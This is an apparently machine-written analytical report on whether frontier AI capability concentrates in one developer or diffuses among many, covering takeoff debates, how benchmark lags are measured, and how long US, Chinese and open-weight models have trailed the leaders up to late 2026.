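# Whether AI capability spreads among many developers or concentrates in one leader, and what each pattern means for competition

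## What it means for AI capability to spread or concentrate

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When one of them produces a system that can do something new, rivals may reach the same level within months, so the capability spreads. Or the company, or the country it belongs to, may extend its lead, so the capability concentrates. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about which pattern to expect. The answer matters to governments that fear falling behind, customers who pay for AI, and workers whose jobs it changes.

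An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the function performs well, for instance at predicting the next word of a text. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies have raised their spending on training compute exponentially because more of it generally yields a more capable model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date.

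A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets other software call the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. By the measurements in *Open-weight models*, a running list from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months since late 2025.

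### Building, access and use

Saying that a capability has spread may mean that other developers have learned to build it, that other people can use it, or that people do use it in their daily work. These are three stages of diffusion, and a capability can reach one without reaching another.

An AI capability can be widely available while only one company is able to build it, as happened with OpenAI's o1. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and paying customers could use it immediately. No other developer had yet shown that it could build such a model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which Epoch AI describes as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

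A developer that keeps a model's weights private can raise the price of access, refuse a customer or shut out a whole country, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those people can run and modify the model, but downloading it doesn't give them the training data, chips or experienced staff they would need to build a better one.

Use can lag further still. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2025 that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models like o1 nearly a year after the first release. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching ChatGPT users to them automatically. Counting users can also overstate how much the technology is used. Their earlier essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a survey in which 40%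 of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the technology accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor use their own terms for these steps. Invention is the development of new methods, innovation is turning them into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally software that fits each person's wishes. Diffusion in this sense starts only once a product exists. Writers on the AI race mostly use the word more loosely, to include the spread of the ability to build AI.

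Organisations are typically slow to use AI because they have to retrain people and redesign their work. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that attackers face fewer such obstacles. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Attackers may be able to use a capability like that within an afternoon of getting access to it.

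### How fast the frontier moves, and how far apart the rivals stand

How fast AI capability advances is separate from how concentrated it is. Five companies can stay within weeks of one another while the frontier advances quickly, and one company can hold a lead of years even when progress is slow.

The capability gap between a leader and a follower depends on both the follower's delay and the speed of progress. Suppose the follower is always four months behind. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader's system scores about 1.26 times as high as the follower's (two to the power of one third). If the measure doubles every month, the leader's system scores sixteen times as high, even though the delay is still four months.

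Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the passage of advanced AI from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Concentration depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the leader's head start. A developer four months behind the leader has barely started when a takeoff that lasts days is over, but goes through almost exactly what the leader does in one that lasts thirty years.

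Gradual progress does not guarantee many winners. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a leading project can lengthen its lead without a sudden jump if it keeps its own inventions secret, buys or copies everyone else's, and has enough money to continue. The opposing view is that no project will out-invent the rest of the world combined, that trade and theft spread technology, and that weaker parties form coalitions against a frontrunner. The disagreement is largely about whether a leader can afford to keep its technology to itself, since AI companies pay for the next model by selling access.

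### Who is ahead of whom

"The leader" may be a company, a country, or closed models as a group compared with open ones. It may also be a firm at another layer of the supply chain, which runs from chips through data centres and models to consumer and business products. One event can affect these comparisons differently. A Chinese open-weight model that reaches the frontier narrows the gap between countries and the gap between open and closed models, but leaves the supply of advanced chips as concentrated as before.

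Control of an AI system can also be spread more widely than the ability to build it. The researcher Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7* that the copies of one AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone dominance, because different owners would direct different copies. One company would have won the contest to build the system, but many owners would hold the power that comes from using it.

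Two buyers can disagree about whether the same capability gap is closing. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the work every few hours and wants the agent to get as many of these short stretches right as possible. Success cannot exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually serve this engineer about as well as expensive ones. The other wants the longest task that an agent can finish with tolerable errors. That length has no upper limit, so the developer with the biggest budget keeps an advantage. The researchers expect "Concentration in some areas; diffusion in others."

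### Five positions

The public argument took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, in which "foom" refers to an AI very quickly improving its own capabilities. Yudkowsky thought this growth could be local, with one system redesigning itself and leaving the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected growth to spread through the whole economy as many teams contributed small innovations and traded or copied them. Although they differed over where growth would happen, Hanson did not predict slow change. He had already modelled an economy in which computers run scanned human brains as workers and output grows very fast.

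Whether AI capability spreads or concentrates depends largely on how much difference one good design idea can make. Grace quotes Hanson, who drew on nine years as an AI researcher, as saying "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". If one developer found a design that let it leap past rivals with similar chips and budgets, and they could not work out how, that would support Yudkowsky's view. A long run of modest improvements, appearing at several developers at about the same time, would favour Hanson's.

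In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the extreme form of concentration a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological and general lead big enough for "complete world domination", in Grace's summary of the relevant chapter. Whether a project gets one depends on the gap between it and the next project, which grows if takeoff is fast, ideas leak slowly, or staying ahead becomes easier once a project is far enough in front. Bostrom also thought the holder might go on to form a "singleton", a single global decision-maker.

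Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Grace's discussion of the chapter that new technologies usually diffuse because even a small group with a technical edge does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. This is a strong reply, but the jump required depends on the budget. By the same arithmetic, a project spending a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump to outcompete the world, which is much easier to imagine.

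Short leads today do not refute Bostrom, who considered gaps of a few months to a few years historically normal. A large acceleration at the frontier would be a better test of his mechanism. The mechanism would look weak if followers still kept pace, and strong if the capability gap widened as progress sped up or if leaders stopped selling their best models because they gained more by keeping them.

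Christiano (2018) developed the gradualist case in *Takeoff speeds*, starting from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that someone will therefore build a slightly worse artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, before anyone builds a good one. The worse version would already transform the economy, so no project would go straight from an ordinary world to supremacy. His test for this "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so "slow" is a misleading label for such rapid change.

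Christiano considers the comparison of humans with chimpanzees the best objection to the gradual view, because a modest biological difference produced a vast difference in power. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, whereas developers will work to make each generation of AI useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. Weaker systems that earn a great deal and change whole industries support the gradual view, while a sudden jump after a period in which they achieve little would count against it. The output test may come too late to be useful, since a leader could secure its position before growth statistics change.

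In August 2025, David Sacks, an investor and the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and that companies kept leapfrogging one another. By his reasoning, neither should happen if one company had achieved a rapid takeoff. Sacks counted five major American companies at the frontier and welcomed this as a safeguard against monopoly, but allowed that "this could change".

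Leapfrogging is good evidence that no company had entered a runaway by August 2025, but weak evidence about whether one would later. Continued changes at the top would support Sacks's claim. If one company held first place through release after release, by a growing margin, that would be strong evidence against it.

Sacks's view of close competition also depended on who was competing. He considered it healthy among American companies but a threat once it included a Chinese one. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on Frontend Code Arena, an AI evaluation platform, and scored near the frontier on other tests. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

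Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the adoption of AI rather than on frontier development. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, even if methods improve very quickly, because products, habits and institutions change slowly. As part of their evidence, they list about 50 uses of machine learning for consequential decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk prediction. Most of these still run on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They reject fast takeoff, and argue in their newsletter that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the technology.

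The two come close to Sacks's view on the ability to build AI. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities "within months", and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They accept chip export controls as a modest way to preserve a lead in innovation, but doubt that these can keep dangerous capabilities scarce.

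Benchmark results are little evidence for or against this position. Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers who found their view more convincing after a disappointing GPT-5 that the release was not evidence for it, just as a breakthrough the next day would not be evidence against it. The rate at which people adopt new applications is a better test. If hospitals, courts and banks handed consequential decisions to new models within a year or two of release, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, whichever company had built the models.

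## How a lead is measured

Each of these positions implies something about how far the leader is ahead of its followers and whether the gap is growing. Commentators usually state the gap in months, but that figure can mean several things, and for a single pair of models it may vary by a factor of three depending on which is meant.

### Points and months

The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same scale at a given date. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work before the follower caught up.

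Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 and the leader has been gaining 15 points a year, while the follower's best model scores 155 and the follower gains 10. The score gap is 5 points. The backward-looking lag is four months, because the leader passed 155 four months ago. The forward-looking lag is six months, because the follower will need that long to reach 160 at its present pace. If the leader now stops, and half of the follower's progress had come from studying the leader's new releases, the follower will gain only 5 points a year and the catch-up time will be twelve months.

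The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, and the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower will move from now on. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that people typically mean the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research. Catch-up time is even more speculative, because no leader has stopped and a proper estimate would have to count any stronger model that the leader has withheld from the public.

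Converting a gap in points into months requires assuming a rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general scale of model capability, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. A seven-point gap equals a lead of six months at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one.

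### How many tests become one score

Measuring a lag requires a scale that stays usable for years, and single benchmarks rarely do. Once the best models all score near 100%, the test can no longer tell them apart, and researchers move on to a harder one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting one statistical model to many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the ECI. The formula is

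$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

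A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same models should score 25% and 72%. A ten-point ECI lead therefore appears as a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

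A fitting procedure adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works because the results overlap. If several models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a newer model that has taken only the second can still be compared with the older ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave the procedure no release dates or compute figures, so the steady rise in capability they found over time was not built into the method.

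The units are arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time.

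Ho and colleagues compress a model's abilities into one number, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions account for about 81% of the variation in the real results. The exceptions matter when someone claims a lead in a particular field. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but fell short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A developer can therefore lead by a few months overall and still be behind in one of these areas.

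Equal distances on the scale may not represent equal differences in capability. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be as impressive at the bottom as at the top. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to prefer time lags to score gaps. Finding when the frontier passed a follower's level requires only the order of the models' scores and their release dates.

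Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a popular and simpler alternative, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of test scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category supplies a quarter of the total. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 average 26.0.

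The index cannot exceed 100% because none of its components can. One of the nine tests produces an open-ended result, an Elo rating like those of chess players. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model rated 3,000 on that test therefore gets the same score as one rated 2,500.

A plain average also doesn't adjust for tests getting harder. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 44. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, a later comparison, also gives Kimi K3 a 44, although Kimi K3 is eight points higher on the ECI. The company had changed the tests in between. Anyone who uses this index to chart leads over time has to rescore the old models on the new version first.

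### The lag of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September, Kimi K3 has 157.33 and Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring public model on the day of the announcement, has 162.48. The gap is about 5 points, or one doubling of the time horizon by Epoch's rough conversion.

The backward-looking lag is the time from when the frontier passed Kimi K3's score of 157.33 to 16 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.22, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.55. Those releases came 161 and 133 days before 16 July, so the lag is between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Another method is to draw a straight line through the frontier models and find where it crosses 157.33. Epoch's line crosses it around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

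Other estimates for the same model range from just over one month to nearly a year. The longer ECI estimates in the table come from scaling01, who wrote within days of the announcement and used a preliminary ECI score of 155.53.

| Measure | Scale | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking, neighbouring models | ECI, September score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward-looking, trend line | ECI, September score | 5.1 |
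| Backward-looking, trend lines | ECI, preliminary score | 6.1 |
| Backward-looking, neighbouring models | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward-looking, trend lines | Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 |
| Forward-looking, Chinese trend line | ECI, preliminary score | 11.0 (8.7 to 14.4) |

The largest disagreement among the backward-looking figures comes from the choice of scale. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. The ECI also drew on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The shorter lag is a reasonable guide for choosing a coding assistant, but the longer one is the right measure of whether China had matched the United States in general capability.

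scaling01's forward-looking estimate uses a different target, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with chosen partners on 7 April and which scores an estimated 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that level on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic did. Counting from Kimi K3's announcement, which fits the definition above more closely, gives a wait of 7.7 months. Mythos Preview does not affect the backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 is far below its level. A leader can therefore extend its real advantage with a withheld model without changing the most commonly quoted measure.

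The preliminary score was 1.8 points too low. At the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 measured for Moonshot, that is about a month and a half of progress, so the forecast was probably too pessimistic about the Chinese side by roughly that much. A model's score can also change without a retest, because Epoch AI refits every capability score whenever new results arrive. An earlier Epoch AI table lists Fable 5 at 161.00 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.91. A lag calculated from one model's new score and another's old score can be wrong by weeks.

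Sampling error is bigger than any of these revisions. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which includes the central scores of the models ranked just above and below it. With the trend line held fixed, Kimi K3's lag is about three months at the top of its interval and more than seven at the bottom. Even Fable 5's interval, which starts at 159.3, overlaps slightly with Kimi K3's. The order of these two models is more certain than the overlap suggests, because some of the error is common to both. A badly estimated benchmark shifts the score of every model that took it. But if a single release appears to shrink a lag from five months to four, that change is well within the sampling error.

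A lag also grows by a day every day between releases, then drops when a new model comes out. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.55, a level the American frontier had passed between 18 November and 11 December 2025. China's lag was therefore between seven and eight months that day, but about five months the next. Averages over several years, such as the seven months that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models since 2023, are steadier than a measurement from a single day.

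Companies finish their models before they release them. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the partners did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If leaders test their models for longer than followers do, lags based on release dates understate how far ahead the leaders are. scaling01 suggests that safety testing could add another month to the American lead over China.

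### Scores with and without a ceiling

Whether the gap eventually closes is a separate question from how long the lag is, and the choice of measure can determine the answer before anyone collects data. The argument began with *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). As Fogelson and colleagues summarise it, the paper compares a frontier developer that raises its spending exponentially with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. The meek developer still improves, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms spread to everyone.

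Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, better hardware means a dollar buys 1.36 times as much computing each year, and better algorithms and data make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year. The frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows more than elevenfold.

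Gundlach and colleagues looked at loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, so the gap between the two developers is

$$\Delta L = A\,C_{\text{meek}}^{-\alpha} - A\,C_{\text{frontier}}^{-\alpha}$$

where *A* and α are positive constants (this α has nothing to do with the slope of a benchmark). Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows. The gap widens at first, while the frontier developer's loss falls faster, then peaks and disappears.

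Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between two developers also eventually closes on any measure that has an upper bound, rises smoothly with compute and never falls. Both scores keep rising but cannot pass the upper bound, so they approach the same limit even though one developer has exponentially more compute.

If the measure has no ceiling, whether the gap lasts depends on how fast the measure grows with compute. Suppose the meek developer's compute is multiplied by *a* each year and the frontier developer's by a larger number *b*. After *t* years, the logarithms of their compute differ by *t*(log *b* − log *a*) plus their initial difference, and this gap widens every year. If we take the logarithm a second time, the difference approaches a constant, log(log *b* / log *a*). A gap therefore persists forever if the measure grows in a regular way and at least as fast as the log of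 the log of compute, and closes if the measure grows more slowly.

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. That puts the ECI well above the dividing line. The ECI gap between these two imaginary developers would widen indefinitely, even though their scores on every benchmark in the ECI would eventually meet.

As models improve, a leader's advantage can shrink when measured by accuracy on a fixed test but grow when measured by the length of task a model can complete. If a leader fails on 0.1% of steps and a follower on 1%, and a task succeeds only if every step does, then the leader scores 99% on a test of ten-step tasks and the follower scores 90%. The longest task each completes half the time is about 690 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, the test scores become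 99.9% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to about one. The task lengths become about 6,900 and 690 steps. The leader's is still ten times the follower's, but the difference has grown from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

Neither measure is correct in general. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines can keep getting stronger relative to one another for a very long time, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. For someone who wants to beat human players, the gap between engines closed years ago. The same may be true of dangerous capabilities that become harmful once a model passes some threshold, such as guiding a novice through a step in making a weapon. But there is no such threshold for the number of targets an attacker can hit at once.

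A developer's lag can grow even as its score gap shrinks. In the model of Fogelson and colleagues, the meek developer follows the frontier's path at about 55% of its speed, so its backward-looking lag grows by more than five months every year, even in years when its test scores converge with the leader's. A meek developer that was level with GPT-4 in March 2023 would have been about eighteen months behind by July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind, so Moonshot must have been raising its spending or learning from the leaders in some way beyond the general progress of the field.

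The theorem is a limited guide to the next few years because the gap on a bounded measure rises before it falls, and the proof doesn't establish when it peaks. It also assumes that progress in algorithms reaches everyone. If leaders keep their best methods secret, convergence takes longer, though it still happens as long as some progress is shared. Where only first place counts, as in a contract that goes to the best bidder, a tiny remaining advantage may be worth as much as a large one.

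A ceiling on scores does not explain the disagreement over Kimi K3. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never do so on the ECI. A ceiling can narrow the gap between two scores but cannot reverse their order. When scaling01 adjusted the index scores to remove the compression near the top, the leading Chinese developers still had faster spells of progress than the American ones. The projected overtaking must therefore come from what the index tests or how developers prepare for it.

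### Preparing for the test, and paying for the answer

Developers know what is on the public tests, and Cloutier and colleagues explain that a company can build practice environments that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks and train its model on them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models. If they do, the real gap between open and closed models is larger than the measured one, which Epoch AI gives as an average lag of four months and 8 points for 2026.

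One way to prevent gaming is to keep test questions secret, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% for this reason. This helps only with models that its own staff test. Companies choose which benchmarks to report at launch. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 observed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and that none tested long documents, cybersecurity or biology.

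Experience using models is a partial check on test scores. Cloutier and colleagues built a composite of agent tests on which, they say, Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5. But they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, so even the people who chose the tests don't choose a model by the results. Their preference isn't a clean measure of capability either, because it partly reflects the better products Anthropic has built around its model.

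Neither the ECI nor the Artificial Analysis index includes price in the score. Artificial Analysis separately publishes a cost per task, which is the total cost of running the tests divided by the number of tasks. At their highest effort settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 53 at $3.26 a task and Kimi K3 scores 44 at $2.00. At its lowest setting, Astra scores 46 at $0.82 a task, which is slightly better than Kimi K3's best performance for less than half the price. On this index, the leader was therefore ahead on price as well.

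## How long leads have lasted since 2023

Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score among released models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table traces the record using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The margin is the number of points by which the new holder beat the old record.

| Company | Record models | From | Days | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
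| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 2.4 |
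| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | 0.8 |

The record passed from one company to another nine times in the 1,183 days up to 9 June 2026. OpenAI held it for 1,020 of those days, or 86%, Anthropic for 124 and Google for 39. GPT-4's first year makes up a third of OpenAI's total, but OpenAI also held the record for 80% of the time after that. Some of the dates are uncertain by a few days. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI said o1 held the record for 98 days, six fewer than the table implies. By that count, Google's first lead would have started on 25 March 2025 and lasted 22 days instead of 16.

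In the same analysis, the median record-setting model since GPT-4 held first place for about seven weeks. Companies held it longer than individual models did because OpenAI often beat its own record. OpenAI's last three periods in first place each lasted 180 to 216 days.

In eight of the nine changes of leader, Epoch's 90% intervals are too wide to show that the new leader was better than the old one. Claude 3 Opus, for example, overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year, by a third of a point, or less than three weeks of progress at the pace of the time. The exception is o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the table, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than six points.

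Margins at a changeover are small partly because a company takes the record as soon as it beats the old score by any amount. Between changeovers, the leader could be further ahead. On 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 and the best model from any other company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.9. Their intervals do not overlap, and the 3.4-point gap equals almost three months of progress at 14 points a year. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI was 4.0 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, but a day later it was 0.8 points behind.

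The ECI data end on 1 September, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with it, at 53 points on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index in second place in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. If Anthropic had led without a break since June, its lead would have lasted 177 days by then. But OpenAI could easily lead on one index while tying on another, so these rankings don't settle whether the ECI record changed hands again.

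### How soon rivals matched each record

How long another company took to match a record is better evidence about diffusion than how long the record stood, because a leader that keeps improving can stay first while its rivals keep reaching its earlier levels. The last column of the next table shows this matching time for OpenAI's main record models, based on Epoch's September scores. It counts a record as matched once any other company came within one point, a difference far smaller than the measurement error.

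| OpenAI model | Released | First match from another company | Days to match | Days to within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 352 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 69 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | 56 |
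| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 47 |

GPT-4 led for a year, and no model since has led for as long. Other companies have since taken between seven weeks and seven months to match OpenAI's record scores, and at most about four months to come within a point of them. The seven-month figure, for o3, depends on a small difference in scores, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after only 84 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek was the first to match o1-mini, ahead of all of OpenAI's American rivals.

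The waits in this table haven't grown, as they should have if the leader had been pulling away. This is fairly strong evidence of diffusion among the top companies, but that group is very small. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Mistral all released models during these years without ever leading the ECI. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. Rivals close behind the leader have usually been other American companies with billions to spend.

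### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have typically trailed closed ones by three to six months, though the figure depends heavily on how "catching up" is defined.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models reached a given ECI score an average of 3.5 months after closed models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, across the range of scores both groups had reached. Epoch counted a model as having caught up if the remaining difference was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as matching GPT-4, with a score of 126, after about 14 months. By the same standard, the gap closed for seven weeks in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its release in July until o1-mini came out in September.

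Epoch AI used a different calculation in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date when the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model to have the higher central score.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap was widening. The interval around the older estimate includes four months, and one calculation averages over levels of capability while the other averages over days.

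Raschka's figures are more recent and use the Progress Index. He starts from the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first closed model with at least the same score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

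The two shortest lags are more than two years apart, with no clear trend between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. By then Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi, the best Chinese one. Among closed models, the best American one was ahead of the best Chinese one.

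Counting from the release of the weights also lengthens the lag slightly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. If it published them on the 27th, people could use the model but not download it for 11 of the 95 days in Kimi K3's lag. Those days matter to someone who wants to run a model privately, but they are of little use in estimating when Moonshot learned to build it.

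### Cybersecurity and less familiar tests

Epoch AI's four-month figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed-model companies don't always release their most capable models.

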